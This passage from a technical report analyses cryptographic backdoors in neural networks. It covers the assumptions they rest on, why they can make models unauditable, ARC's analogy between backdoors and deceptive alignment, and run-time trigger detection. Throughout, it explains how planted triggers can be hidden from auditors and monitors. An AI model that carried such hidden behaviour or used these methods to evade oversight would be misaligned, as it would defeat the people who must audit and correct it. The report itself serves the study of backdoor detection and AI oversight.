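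Choudhary and colleagues come closest to a result for language models in one respect, because their proof depends only on how they change the weights and not on what the network is for. They note that something similar might therefore work for the fully connected layers of a language model. But they have tested only image classifiers, and they leave open whether a text prompt could carry the trigger's signal. The proof would also still compare the backdoored network with a noisy copy, not with an ordinarily trained network. Eggen and colleagues expect that a proof about ordinary training would first require a mathematical description of the distribution of trained weights.

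## How secure the hardness assumptions are

Four of the five theorems in that table hold only if some problem is hard, and nobody has proved any of these problems hard. Some assumptions have much better evidence than others.

### From one-way functions to obfuscation

Cryptographers call an assumption weak if little has to be true for it to hold, so the weakest assumptions are the safest to rely on. The table lists the assumptions from weakest to strongest.

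| Assumption | What depends on it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One-way functions exist | The signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues | Many unrelated candidates, of which one is enough |
| Lattice problems are hard in the worst case | Their Fourier-feature backdoor, and the strength of the backdoor by Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa | Decades of failed attacks on problems that encryption relies on |
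| Sparse PCA is hard | Their ReLU backdoor, and the one by Choudhary and colleagues | A reduction from planted clique, which has resisted efficient attacks |
| Secure obfuscation and one-way functions exist | The obfuscated networks of Kalavasis and colleagues | Constructions that combine several assumptions |

One-way functions come first because every other row includes or implies them. Cryptographers know how to build a one-way function from any two sources of models that differ statistically and can be sampled efficiently, but that no efficient procedure can tell apart.

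The order of the next two rows is a judgement based on the evidence. A known search solves planted clique in roughly n^(log n) steps, only slightly more than polynomial, whereas the best known attacks on general lattices take close to exponential time. Far more people have also tried to break lattice problems, because encryption standards depend on them.

Obfuscation comes last because it needs several assumptions to hold at once. The best-supported constructions rely on pairings, which are special maps on elliptic curves, and on assumptions about noisy equations and very simple pseudorandom generators. All of these assumptions must hold against attackers with more than polynomial time, and a large quantum computer would break the one about pairings.

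### Why P ≠ NP would not be enough

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient procedure can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an efficient procedure can check a proposed proof of a "yes". If the two were equal, every assumption in the table would fail, because an auditor who can quickly check a key could also quickly find one. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in early December 2026.

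A proof that P ≠ NP would not establish that any of the backdoors is undetectable. It would mean that every efficient procedure for certain problems fails on some inputs, but those inputs might be so rare that nobody could produce one on purpose. Snoogle needs to produce a hard instance every time it trains a model, along with the key that solves it.

The planted clique problem shows the difference between worst-case and average-case hardness. Deciding whether a network contains a group of a given size whose points are all connected to each other is NP-complete, so no efficient algorithm can solve every instance unless P = NP. But if someone plants a group of 10,000 in a random network of a million points, an auditor can find it by counting connections. An ordinary point has about 500,000, give or take 500, and each member of the group has about 5,000 more. If the planted group has only 100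 members, the surplus is about 50, which is too small to stand out from the random variation. The backdoors depend on this smaller group being hard to find, which P ≠ NP does not imply.

Lattice problems come nearer to closing this gap, because the reduction by Bruna and colleagues covers even the hardest lattices. But the lattice problems in that reduction require only approximate answers, with a tolerance that grows with the dimension. Experts do not believe these problems are NP-complete, so cryptographers still have to assume more than P ≠ NP.

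### What a failure would expose

If one-way functions did not exist, an efficient auditor could find every backdoor whose secrecy depends only on computational hardness. Anyone could also forge digital signatures, which would be a much bigger security problem than hidden backdoors.

Somebody is much more likely to break one particular signature scheme. Snoogle could then use another scheme in its next model, but it could not change the models it had already delivered, so a bank that kept the weights could try attacks discovered later. For example, anyone with a large quantum computer could elicit backdoors that use Ed25519, one of the schemes that Ngo and colleagues tested, by working out the signing key from the verification key.

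If lattice problems turned out to be easy, the proof that the Fourier-feature backdoor is undetectable would no longer hold. The backdoor would probably become detectable as well, since finding its key is a lattice problem.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa's proof that planted and honest networks are statistically close uses no hardness assumption, so it would hold even if P = NP, but their claim that outsiders cannot find pairs of inputs with nearly equal outputs would fail. Suppose a first layer compresses 10,000 inputs to 100 units, and a change to the input is scored by its largest effect on any unit, on a scale where a random pattern of +1s and −1s scores about 1. Ignoring constants, the planted key scores about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the best efficient algorithm cited in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* scores about 0.1. The lattice assumption rules out efficient methods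 that score much below 0.01. Without it, outsiders might be able to match the key-holder, on honest networks of this kind as well as planted ones.

If an efficient algorithm for Sparse PCA were found, an auditor could use it to test the ReLU network directly, because the network's weights are the problem's input samples. For the classifiers of Choudhary and colleagues, the auditor would first subtract the original classifier's weights. If an efficient algorithm were found only for planted clique, we would lose the main evidence that Sparse PCA is hard, but it might still be hard, because the reduction shows that solving Sparse PCA would solve planted clique, not the reverse.

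If Snoogle's obfuscation were broken, an auditor might be able to read the circuit and find the stored string t = G(s), which would make the backdoor detectable. The auditor would still have to invert G to get the seed s, so the backdoor would remain unelicitable.

### Attacks found in 2026

AI systems found several new attacks on cryptography during 2026, some of them on close relatives of these problems.

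Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers found in July with the model Claude Mythos Preview. The first exploits a previously unnoticed symmetry in HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the researchers recovered a key for HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge, in about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. If Snoogle had built its backdoor with HAWK-256, an inspector who found the verification circuit could have started making triggers within hours. The attack does not extend to lattice cryptography in general. The second attack is on the cipher AES-128, reduced from ten rounds to seven. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous version but still needs an impractical amount of data.

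A September paper, *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026), studies the unstructured form of LWE behind the Fourier-feature backdoor. It proves that an algorithm can distinguish LWE equations from random ones in time 2^Θ(n/ln ln n), where Θ hides a constant factor. This is only slightly less than exponential, because ln ln n grows very slowly, from about 1.9 to 5.4 as n goes from a thousand to 10¹⁰⁰. The algorithm also needs either very small errors or a modulus that grows faster than any polynomial. The usual worst-case proof for LWE uses a polynomial modulus and errors of at least about √n, and those parameters meet neither condition. Even where the algorithm works, it is far too slow to affect the backdoor theorem, which only rules out polynomial-time auditors.

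In October, Anthropic and OpenAI both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each, and ETH held that every algorithm for it needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, and the Lean proof checker has verified the proof. Cook (2026) describes a simpler refutation, which came a month later, in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. None of the backdoor theorems assumes ETH. Popular AI (2026) also points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that refuting ETH does not establish that P equals NP.

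The refutation does lead to new attacks on structured lattices, whose extra algebraic symmetry makes encryption faster. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) translates structured LWE with binary secrets into a network of logical constraints and applies the new methods to that network. ChatGPT wrote most of the derivation. The attack is slightly subexponential if the errors are small enough, but it would be faster than existing attacks only at astronomically large problem sizes.

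A bigger advance against structured lattices came in November, when Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for module lattices, the family used in the main post-quantum standards. Its running time is n^O(log n) when the number of structured components is fixed and their size n grows. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that this surprised cryptographers because they had treated structured lattices as being as hard as generic ones, since the most practical attacks ignore the structure.

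The proof for the Fourier-feature backdoor starts from general, unstructured lattices, as does the hardness claim of Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of outside cryptographers, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better classical attack on mainstream systems using either structured or unstructured lattices. The group considers this meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard Anthropic tried, and the group asks AI companies to publish how much effort they put into failed attacks.

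A new attack on elliptic curves also appeared in November. 菅野's Japanese article *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Is it true that ECDSA has been broken?") discusses a deterministic, subexponential algorithm for computing discrete logarithms, a problem that must be hard for elliptic-curve signatures to be secure. The attack matters little for obfuscation, because subexponential attacks were already known for the curves used for pairings.

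None of these results concerns planted clique or Sparse PCA. The lack of such results is less reassuring than the failed attacks on lattices, because no major encryption standard depends on either problem and fewer people have a reason to attack them.

A construction can also fail while its assumption holds. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to attack published schemes, many of them based on lattices, and broke eight. In one, a commitment that was supposed to bind its maker to a single message could be opened to any message. None of the attacks solved the underlying hard problem. One recurring cause was a distribution that differed from the one in the proof, and a backdoor could easily have the same flaw. Snoogle's proof covers weights drawn from an exact distribution, so a faulty sampler or badly rounded weights could make the backdoor detectable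 without anyone solving a lattice problem.

### Large dimensions and actual networks

Theorems establish asymptotic security by proving what happens as some size grows. Concrete security is about how many steps the best attack takes on a particular network with a particular key. One can be a very poor guide to the other.

CIRG estimates that the quantum attack on module lattices would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest standard sizes. The formula n^(log₂ n) gives only 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ steps for the standards' component size of n = 256, but it leaves out constants and a factor in the exponent that grows with the number of components. One of the smallest standard sizes is ML-DSA-44, the standardised successor to the Dilithium2 signatures that Ngo and colleagues put into image classifiers. A backdoor that uses ML-DSA-44 is therefore safe from this attack for now.

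The ETH result is more extreme. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

The same gap can hurt an attacker who relies on a hardness theorem. Even if a proof shows that no efficient auditor succeeds as n grows, an auditor could still succeed in an afternoon at n = 10, the number of non-zero key entries in the main network that Collins and colleagues built. In the million-pixel example, the proof guarantees only the hardness of a 100-dimensional problem, whereas ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of the encryption standard, has a secret of 512 numbers. To get 512 dimensions while changing no more than the cube root of the number of inputs, Snoogle would need an image with about 134 million pixels. If it were willing to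 change the square root, it would need only 262,144 pixels. Even then, the security might not match the standard's, because it also depends on the size of the errors.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa tested the lattice algorithm LLL on their own backdoor at small sizes. With 50 inputs and 15 units, LLL failed to find the key as long as the key's effects cancelled to no better than about one part in 100,000. A key whose effects cancelled more closely would be stronger but would risk discovery. Beyond 50 inputs, they expect rounding errors to defeat LLL however closely the effects cancel. An auditor could run LLL with more digits, but this would not restore digits already lost from the stored weights. The tests covered only one algorithm on very small layers, so they are limited evidence of how a large layer would withstand a determined attack.

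For Sparse PCA, the hardness assumption leaves even more room for doubt at realistic sizes. Choudhary and colleagues assume that the problem is hard when the extra variance θ is much smaller than

k √(log d / t)

where d is the number of inputs to a layer, t is the number of weight vectors and k is the number of non-zero entries in the secret direction. With d = t = 512 and k = 22, this comes to about 2.4. Whether θ = 1 is small enough, or only θ = 0.1, the assumption does not settle, since "much smaller" describes a trend as d grows.

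The choice of k matters just as much. The assumption allows k to be any fixed power of d up to its square root. With k = 22, an auditor who tried every possible set of non-zero positions would have about 2¹²⁷ sets to check. With k = 4, roughly the fourth root of 512, there are only 2.8 billion. A desktop computer could check them all, and would find the planted direction if its variance could be distinguished from chance.

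## Does undetectability rule out worst-case guarantees from interpretability?

Suppose the bank's auditor has an efficient interpretability method that analyses a model's weights and either certifies the model or doesn't. The certificate is a worst-case guarantee that no small change to any application will flip the model's decision. The method takes in a model and returns one of two outputs, so it is a distinguisher, however much understanding goes into the answer. If no efficient distinguisher can tell Snoogle's backdoored models from clean ones, the method must certify both at almost the same rate, and every certificate it gives to a backdoored model is false.

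### How often the method certifies a backdoored model

Let p be the probability that the method certifies a clean model, and let a be the largest distinguishing advantage that the theorem allows. Then

Pr[method certifies a backdoored model] ≥ p − a

Suppose the method certifies 95% of clean models. For the Fourier-feature network, a is negligible, so the method also certifies 95% of Snoogle's networks, to within a difference too small to measure. For the deep networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, a was about 0.1 in the example with 10,000 inputs and 100 units, so the method certifies at least about 85% of the backdoored networks in that example.

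These rates determine how much the bank learns from a certificate. If the bank thinks one supplier in ten is dishonest, a certificate leaves that estimate at 10% when a is negligible. With a = 0.1, a certificate lowers the estimate to 9% at best, and a refusal could raise it to 25%, but the supplier would still probably be honest.

Combining several methods does not avoid the bound, because a set of fifty efficient methods, with a rule for combining their results, is itself an efficient method.

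### From verdicts to explanations

Interpretability methods often produce an explanation, such as a circuit diagram or a list of features, rather than a verdict, and the argument covers these too. Suppose the phrase "these weights share a hidden direction" appeared in 40% of a method's explanations of backdoored models and 10% of its explanations of clean ones. An auditor could run the method, search for the phrase, and tell backdoored models from clean ones with an advantage of 0.3, which the theorem rules out. Any phrase, number or diagram that an efficient reader can check for must therefore appear about equally often in both sets of explanations.

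For the statistical result, this follows from the data processing inequality, which Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa use to extend their result from first layers to whole networks. Applying the same procedure to samples from two sources never makes the sources easier to tell apart. Writing an explanation of a network is one such procedure, so the advantage stays below the same bound no matter who reads the explanations or how long they take.

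An explanation of the network can still be true and complete. A copy of the weights is one example, and anyone can use it to compute the decision on any given application, with or without a trigger. But a worst-case guarantee covers all possible applications, and the copy provides no efficient way to tell whether any of them contains a trigger.

An efficient method could not include the Fourier-feature key in its explanation either. A reader could quickly check the key against the hidden weights, so a method that found it with noticeable probability could be used to tell backdoored networks from clean ones, which undetectability rules out.

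### Sound methods must often decline

Suppose the auditor requires a sound method, meaning one that never certifies a backdoored model. The left side of the inequality is then 0, so p ≤ a. If a is negligible, a sound method must decline to certify almost every clean model from the same distribution. If a = 0.1, it must decline to certify at least 90% of them. Accepting false certificates for 1% of backdoored models raises the maximum share of clean models that can be certified only from a to a + 0.01.

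This is true even if every clean model satisfies the guarantee and has a short mathematical proof of it. A backdoored model breaks the guarantee, so it has no correct proof. If an efficient method could find the proofs for clean models from their weights more than a negligible fraction of the time, it could tell clean models from backdoored ones, which undetectability rules out.

The corollary limits how often a sound method succeeds, but it doesn't rule out sound methods. An auditor can run a program that searches for a proof, certifies the model if it finds one, and otherwise outputs "don't know". That program is sound on every model. The theorem only implies that the program will output "don't know" for nearly all models from one distribution, and it may do much better on models from other distributions.

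### Models that an auditor can check

The bank could therefore ask for a model that is easy to certify, such as a decision tree. This is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the input, and each path ends at a leaf marked "approve" or "refuse". Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves, and each question is about a single bit of the application. The bank wants to know whether changing the last eight bits of the loan amount can ever turn a refusal into an approval.

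The auditor pairs each "refuse" leaf with each "approve" leaf and checks whether their paths require opposite values of some bit outside the last eight. If every pair conflicts, no such change exists. Otherwise, the auditor can use a pair that doesn't conflict to write down an application and a change that gets it approved. Checking the pairs, of which there are at most 250,000, covers all 2³⁰⁰ applications, so Snoogle can't hide a trigger of this kind in such a tree.

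Christiano and colleagues found that the class of model matters similarly when a defender judges a suspect input instead of a whole model. In their setting, an efficient defence exists for any class of models that an efficient procedure can learn from random examples. Small decision trees also have a very fast defence if the inputs are uniformly random. But if one-way functions and secure obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for all polynomial-size circuits.

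An honest supplier could also deliver a proof with the weights. The theorems cover auditors who receive a model and perhaps its training data, but not auditors who also receive evidence that a dishonest supplier couldn't produce. But the bank would then have to choose from models for which someone knows how to produce such evidence, and a small decision tree, for example, cannot do what a language model does.

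### Guarantees that a backdoor does not break

The corollary applies only to guarantees that are false of backdoored models. Other guarantees hold even for the networks in the theorems. In a Fourier-feature network whose output weights form a vector of length 1, a change of length r to the input moves the score by at most 2πσr, where σ is the largest factor by which the hidden weights can stretch a vector. An auditor can compute σ quickly. With 64 inputs and 1,200 hidden units, σ is about 43, so a change of length 0.001 moves the score by at most 0.27.

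The auditor can therefore certify that no change of that length flips any decision whose score is more than 0.27 from zero. The certificate is also correct for Snoogle's network, because a key with ten non-zero entries has a length of about 6.3. This worst-case guarantee is weak, but an efficient method can provide it for both clean and backdoored networks.

The deep networks of Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa allow a similar guarantee. The theorem places a limit on the networks' later layers, and other researchers have used this kind of limit to certify that small changes to an input have small effects. The planted key only makes a large change to the input have almost no effect, so the same network can have both an undetectable backdoor and a valid guarantee against small changes.

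### Human analysts

The argument assumes that the whole method is efficient, including any people involved. A method with a thousand analysts would still satisfy this assumption. If each made one judgement per second, day and night for ten years, they would make about 2³⁸ judgements, a tiny fraction of a search through 2¹²⁸ keys.

Human insight is harder to exclude, but an analyst who could recognise Snoogle's Fourier-feature networks by looking at them would have found a shortcut for lattice problems that experts have failed to find for decades. For the networks with a compressing first layer, the bound of about 0.1 applies to every possible procedure, so it covers human judgement whether or not that judgement is an algorithm.

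Analysts could do better with more information than the defender has in these theorems. Choudhary and colleagues let the defender know the general attack, the data distribution and every weight, but not the attacker's random choices. They also exclude defences that operate during training. A researcher at the company that trained a model may have earlier versions of it and records of how the company drew its random numbers. The theorems don't limit what an efficient method can do with this extra information.

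### Models outside the theorems

The inequality is useful only if someone has proved a bound on a, and no one has done so for ordinarily trained language models whose weights the auditor can read. Kaneko observes that attackers install cryptographic backdoors differently from poisoned ones, and a bound proved for one method of installation does not automatically apply to a model produced another way.

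Eggen and colleagues have no such proof for their image classifiers, but they suggest that one would have limited practical value because existing defences that inspect weights already fail against their backdoor. That may be fair for a buyer choosing among today's detectors. But the case against interpretability holds only if every efficient method fails, including those not yet invented, and experiments with existing detectors can't show that.

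Choudhary and colleagues' proof relies on their argument that any sound detector must pass the noisy copy. By "sound" they mean that the detector doesn't reject clean models, whereas a sound certification method doesn't accept backdoored ones. If an auditor finds unexplained noise in the weights, a detector that must label the model "clean" or "backdoored" might be wrong either way, but a certification method can decline to certify the model without error, because declining makes no claim about it.

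### Clean models with bad inputs

When a method declines to certify a clean model, the bank loses something only if the model satisfies the guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues consider a dishonest trainer who imitates a procedure that ensures there are no adversarial examples, so every clean model satisfies the guarantee. A sound method would then have to decline to certify nearly all of these clean models.

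In the constructions that hide a backdoor from someone reading the weights, the clean models are often less than perfect.

| Construction | A guarantee that the backdoor breaks | Is it true of clean models? |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier features | No change as long as the key flips a decision | Generally not, because random changes can flip decisions too |
| Kalavasis and colleagues, obfuscated networks | No change to the least significant bits flips a decision | Yes, if the network was robust before obfuscation |
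| Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, compressing first layer | No two different inputs have almost the same output | No, because honest networks have such pairs too |
| Choudhary and colleagues, image classifiers | No faint pattern sends most images to one class | Unknown, though the attacker's own pattern usually fails on them |

For Fourier features, a method that does not certify an honestly trained network is usually correct, so the backdoor theorem only rules out a certificate that would have been wrong.

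One possible guarantee for the networks with a compressing first layer is that nobody knows a pair of inputs with almost the same output. This might be true of an honest network and false of Snoogle's, but it is a claim about what people know, and studying the weights cannot establish it.

The obfuscated networks are closest to the imagined case. A robust network remains robust after obfuscation, but a sound method cannot certify it. The bank therefore loses a correct guarantee of robustness, unless it insists on an unobfuscated copy.

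### One model or a whole family

A distinguishing advantage is an average over the many models a supplier might have produced, so a negligible advantage doesn't show that any particular model is beyond analysis. For every backdoored model, there is a short program containing the key that exposes the backdoor, but an auditor without the key doesn't know which program that is.

A bound on the average also allows a method to do very well on some models. With a = 0.1, a method could identify one in ten backdoored models with certainty, without ever flagging a clean one, and reveal nothing about the other nine.

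The average is the right measure for a bank about to receive a model from Snoogle, since the bank can't know in advance which model it will get. But if researchers have spent a year studying a single language model, the theorem bounds their chance of success only if that model can reasonably be regarded as a random draw from a distribution the theorem covers.

### A strong conclusion and a weak one

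The backdoor theorems don't rule out all worst-case guarantees from interpretability. Such guarantees are possible for the decision tree and for the ten-parameter network in the Alignment Research Center's collection, whose behaviour researchers worked out for every pair of inputs.

The weak conclusion, that no efficient method works for every model in a sufficiently rich class, does follow if the cryptographic assumptions hold. One version doesn't need backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues include a proof that a neural network can compute anything that a Boolean circuit of the same depth can. Deciding whether some input makes a circuit output 1 is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no efficient method can correctly decide for every network whether it ever approves a loan.

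Under that older result, the hard networks could be rare and difficult to find. The backdoor theorems show that a supplier can easily produce hard cases, and that a sound method must fail to certify nearly all the clean models that resemble them. This is a much more serious problem for a bank that buys models from strangers.

The question that matters most to many interpretability researchers falls between the two conclusions. It is whether an efficient method could give useful worst-case guarantees about ordinarily trained language models, and the theorems don't settle it. Neel Nanda's doubts about proving the absence of deception, for instance, could be correct even though the strong conclusion does not follow from cryptography.

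### How the researchers interpret their results

Goldwasser and colleagues state the boldest conclusion, that under standard assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must therefore assume that it may have a backdoor. They also call undetectable backdoors a significant roadblock to certifying robustness, whatever robust training algorithm someone might invent. Their reasons are that a proof of undetectability covers every efficient detector and that they have a backdoor for every training procedure.

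The second reason is weaker for interpretability than it sounds. The signature backdoor works with every training procedure, but it is hidden only from testing. The proofs that a backdoor can be hidden from people who read the weights cover only networks with a single random hidden layer. "Roadblock" seems fair for a buyer who has to accept whatever classifier they are given, but "impossible" is too strong without these qualifications.

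Choudhary and colleagues make the claim closest to the corollary, but about alarms instead of certificates. Any efficient detector that flags their backdoored classifiers must flag the noisy clean ones at a comparable rate. If the layers are wide enough, a detector that caught 90% of the backdoored classifiers would also flag about 90% of the clean ones. Designing a detector specifically for this attack would not help, because the limit applies to every efficient detector. They conclude that detection is fundamentally limited and that researchers should look for ways to neutralise backdoors without identifying them.

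This argument is convincing for a platform that has to distinguish the paper's backdoored classifiers from the noisy copies, but less convincing as a claim about backdoors in model weights generally. The paper acknowledges that a network without fully connected final layers would need a different proof.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is more cautious. Its *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* is about models that behave well in training because they reason that they are being trained. It treats the training process as the attacker and concludes that detecting such a model without a particular input is computationally infeasible "under worst-case assumptions". The qualification matters because ARC thinks an unconstrained attacker will always win, while any specific constraint might be unrealistic.

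ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as cryptographic obfuscation. It still takes the possibility of obfuscation seriously because trained networks remain largely unreadable to researchers, and so may be obfuscated in an informal sense. This worry is reasonable but depends on the current state of research. Better tools could make trained networks readable, whereas no efficient tool could defeat the cryptographic constructions unless their assumptions failed.

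ARC is also more hopeful about detection, because developers can observe the entire training process as well as the finished model. In ARC's cryptographic construction, a defender who had the attacker's key could easily tell the original function from the backdoored one, and information about training might help in a similar way. A defender can also wait for an input to arrive and check whether it is a trigger, rather than having to judge the model in advance.

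## Detecting a trigger when it arrives

The bank sees every application before it pays out a loan, so it can ask whether each one is a trigger without first settling whether its model is backdoored. Judging each input as it arrives is called run-time detection, as opposed to static detection, which judges the model without any particular input.

Having the suspect input can make a backdoor much easier to detect. An inspector who has found the signature backdoor's verification circuit can recognise a trigger without being able to make one, so a backdoor that no inspector can trigger may still be easy to detect when an attacker uses it. Christiano and colleagues devised a game to work out when this kind of detection is possible in general.

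### The game, move by move

In this game, Snoogle alters the model to suit a customer's application, instead of altering the application to suit the model as it did in earlier sections. Both sides know the class of functions that the model comes from, such as all decision trees with up to 1,000 leaves. Each function takes n bits and outputs 0 or 1.

1. The attacker picks a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from the class.
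2. Chance draws the trigger x\* from D.
3. The attacker sees x\* and picks a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x\*, and on a random input from D it may disagree with probability at most ε.
4. A coin toss decides what the defender receives, which is either f with a fresh random input from D, or f\* with x\*. The defender answers "accept" or "reject".

The defender gets the full description of the function and can run it on as many random inputs from D as time allows. It should accept f and reject f\*, and it wins automatically if it receives an f\* that breaks the rules. A defender that guesses at random wins half the time. The attacker knows the defender's method from the start, so a good method has to work against every attacker.

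In the bank example, Snoogle first builds an honest classifier. Then a random customer arrives, and Snoogle has one chance to swap in a model that changes the decision for this customer and hardly any others.

### Why chance has to pick the trigger

Suppose Snoogle could see x\* before choosing f. Let the class contain one function for each possible application, and let each function approve only its own application. Snoogle chooses the f that approves only x\*, and an f\* that approves only some other application, picked at random. The two functions disagree on two of the 2³⁰⁰ applications.

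Whichever way the coin lands, the bank receives the same kind of pair, a function that approves one random application and an unrelated application that the function refuses. Even with unlimited computing power, the bank can do no better than guess which way the coin landed. Snoogle has made x\* a special case in the original function and removed that special case from the backdoored version, so there is nothing unusual for the bank to find.

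Under the real rules, the bank wins this game easily. Snoogle has to choose f before x\* is drawn at random, so f will almost certainly refuse x\*. The only function in the class that disagrees with f on x\* is the one that approves x\* and nothing else. The bank can therefore reject any application the model approves, and it will almost never be wrong. Because the trigger is drawn after f but before f\*, Snoogle has to put something unusual into f\*, and the bank can look for it.

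### Relearning the model and taking a vote

How well a defender can do depends on how flexible the class is. Flexibility is usually measured by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "approve if income is at least t" have VC dimension 1, because they can approve or refuse any one applicant, but no such rule approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer. A class with VC dimension 1,000 can produce all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns on some set of 1,000 inputs, so the last answer cannot be inferred from the other 999. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters, according to ARC.

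Theorem 4.1 of Christiano and colleagues gives the best win probability for a defender with unlimited computation. If d is the VC dimension, it is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender wins almost every time if ε is small compared with 1/d, and only then. The proof puts the best win probability between 1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, as long as these are above 1/2. With d = 1,000 and a disagreement rate of one in a million, that is between 98.5% and 99.95%. If the disagreement rate rises to one in a thousand, the upper limit drops to about 50.05%, which is barely better than a coin toss.

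The defender's strategy is to trust the model in general but not on the suspect input. It relearns the function from the model's answers to other inputs and checks what the relearned version would have answered. With the same numbers, this works as follows:

1. The defender draws 200,000 random inputs and labels them with the model's own answers. The chance that any of them falls where f and f\* disagree is at most 20%.
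2. From these examples alone, it predicts the answer to the suspect input. A general method from 1994 gets a random input wrong with probability at most about d/200,000, or 0.5%.
3. It repeats both steps with fresh examples, say 2,000 times, and rejects if more than half of the predictions differ from the model's answer.

The batch size is a compromise, because larger batches would make the predictions more accurate but would also be more likely to include an input that the backdoor affects. Voting corrects for the contaminated batches because the batches are independent. With 2,000 of them, the chance that a quarter or more are contaminated is below one in 20,000. Voting helps less when the suspect input is hard to predict from any batch, which accounts for nearly all of the remaining 1.5% risk of failure.

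The trigger must be random here too. The 0.5% error rate is an average over inputs from D, so a Snoogle that could choose its trigger would choose an input where the predictions are wrong.

No strategy can do much better, because Snoogle can choose 999 inputs on which the class allows any combination of answers. It gives each input a probability of one in a million and sets f's answers to them by coin toss. If the trigger is one of the 999, Snoogle flips the answer to it. The new pattern of answers is as random as the original, so no amount of computing can tell them apart.

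Christiano and colleagues also analyse a defence without retraining. The defender draws a random function from the neighbourhood of the model it received, with closer functions more likely, and compares the two functions' answers on the suspect input. The drawn function is close enough to the model to be right on most inputs, but it need not match the model on any particular one. With a suitable starting distribution over the class, this defence is worse than voting by only a logarithmic factor. It may also take less computation in practice, because a defender could approximate it with small random changes to the model's weights.

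### Efficient defenders

The general prediction method takes exponential time, so the theorem does not give the bank a monitor it could run. For some classes of functions, an efficient learning procedure can replace that method. A class is efficiently PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable if an efficient procedure can take random examples of any function in the class and, with high probability, produce a program that agrees with it on almost all inputs. Christiano and colleagues use such a learner in the voting strategy to get an efficient defence for every efficiently PAC learnable class, provided that ε is smaller than one over some polynomial.

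The reverse does not hold, since a class of functions can be easy to defend but impossible to learn efficiently. Take a class of 2ⁿ functions, each a huge table of random bits. No efficient learner can predict entries it hasn't seen. But any two of the tables disagree on about half of all inputs, so Snoogle cannot find an f\* in the class that agrees with the original function on nearly all inputs, as the rules require. The defender can therefore accept every input.

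That defence is trivial, but the problem becomes more interesting if the description of each function in the class also names one input as an exception and gives the answer for it. Snoogle can now always plant a backdoor by making x\* the exception. The defender can catch it by checking whether the description names the suspect input as the exception, although relearning the function would still be infeasible.

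These examples are artificial, and Christiano and colleagues know of no natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. One candidate is Boolean formulas, which include Read's formula. Boolean formulas are not efficiently learnable if a certain number-theoretic problem is hard, and whether they have an efficient defence is an open question.

### A backdoor built from a punctured key

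Theorem 5.5 shows that Boolean circuits in general have no efficient defence if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attack uses a pseudorandom function, which takes a key K and an input x and returns a bit that looks like a coin toss to anyone without K. In some of these functions, the key's owner can "puncture" K at a chosen input x\*. The punctured key still gives the right bit for every other input, but the bit at x\* looks like a coin toss to someone who has only the punctured key.

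Snoogle's original f is an obfuscated program that contains the key K and uses it to compute a pseudorandom bit for each input. When the trigger x\* arrives, Snoogle punctures K at x\* and writes a second program that stores the wrong bit for x\* and uses the punctured key for every other input. Snoogle then obfuscates this program to get f\*, which differs from f on one input out of 2ⁿ.

To show that an efficient defender cannot tell the two cases apart, the proof changes one into the other in three steps.

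1. Start with f and a random input x. Replace x with x\*. This changes nothing, because chance drew x\* from the same distribution and f does not depend on it.
2. Replace f with an intermediate program that has the punctured key and the correct bit for x\* stored in its code. It gives the same answers as f on every input, so obfuscation hides the replacement.
3. Replace the correct bit with the wrong one, which turns the intermediate program into f\*. A defender who noticed this could tell the correct bit from the wrong one using only the punctured key, and puncturing rules that out.

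Each step changes an efficient defender's chance of answering "reject" by at most a negligible amount, so the defender wins with probability only negligibly above 1/2.

With unlimited computation, the same defender would almost never lose. If the programs are at most a billion bits long, the class has a VC dimension of at most a billion. For 300-bit inputs, Theorem 4.1 then puts the defender's risk of failure below 10⁻⁸⁰. The defender therefore has the information needed to expose the trigger, and the only obstacle is the computation required to extract it.

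The theorem rules out an efficient monitor that works for every circuit, but it does not show that the models people want to use are hard to monitor. Snoogle's f answers every loan application effectively at random, so it would be useless to a bank. The proof also requires the honest f to be obfuscated, as did the result on obfuscated networks.

### Following the path through a decision tree

For small decision trees, the defender doesn't need relearning or voting. It follows the suspect input from the top of the tree to a leaf, counts the different bits tested along the way, and rejects the input if there are too many.

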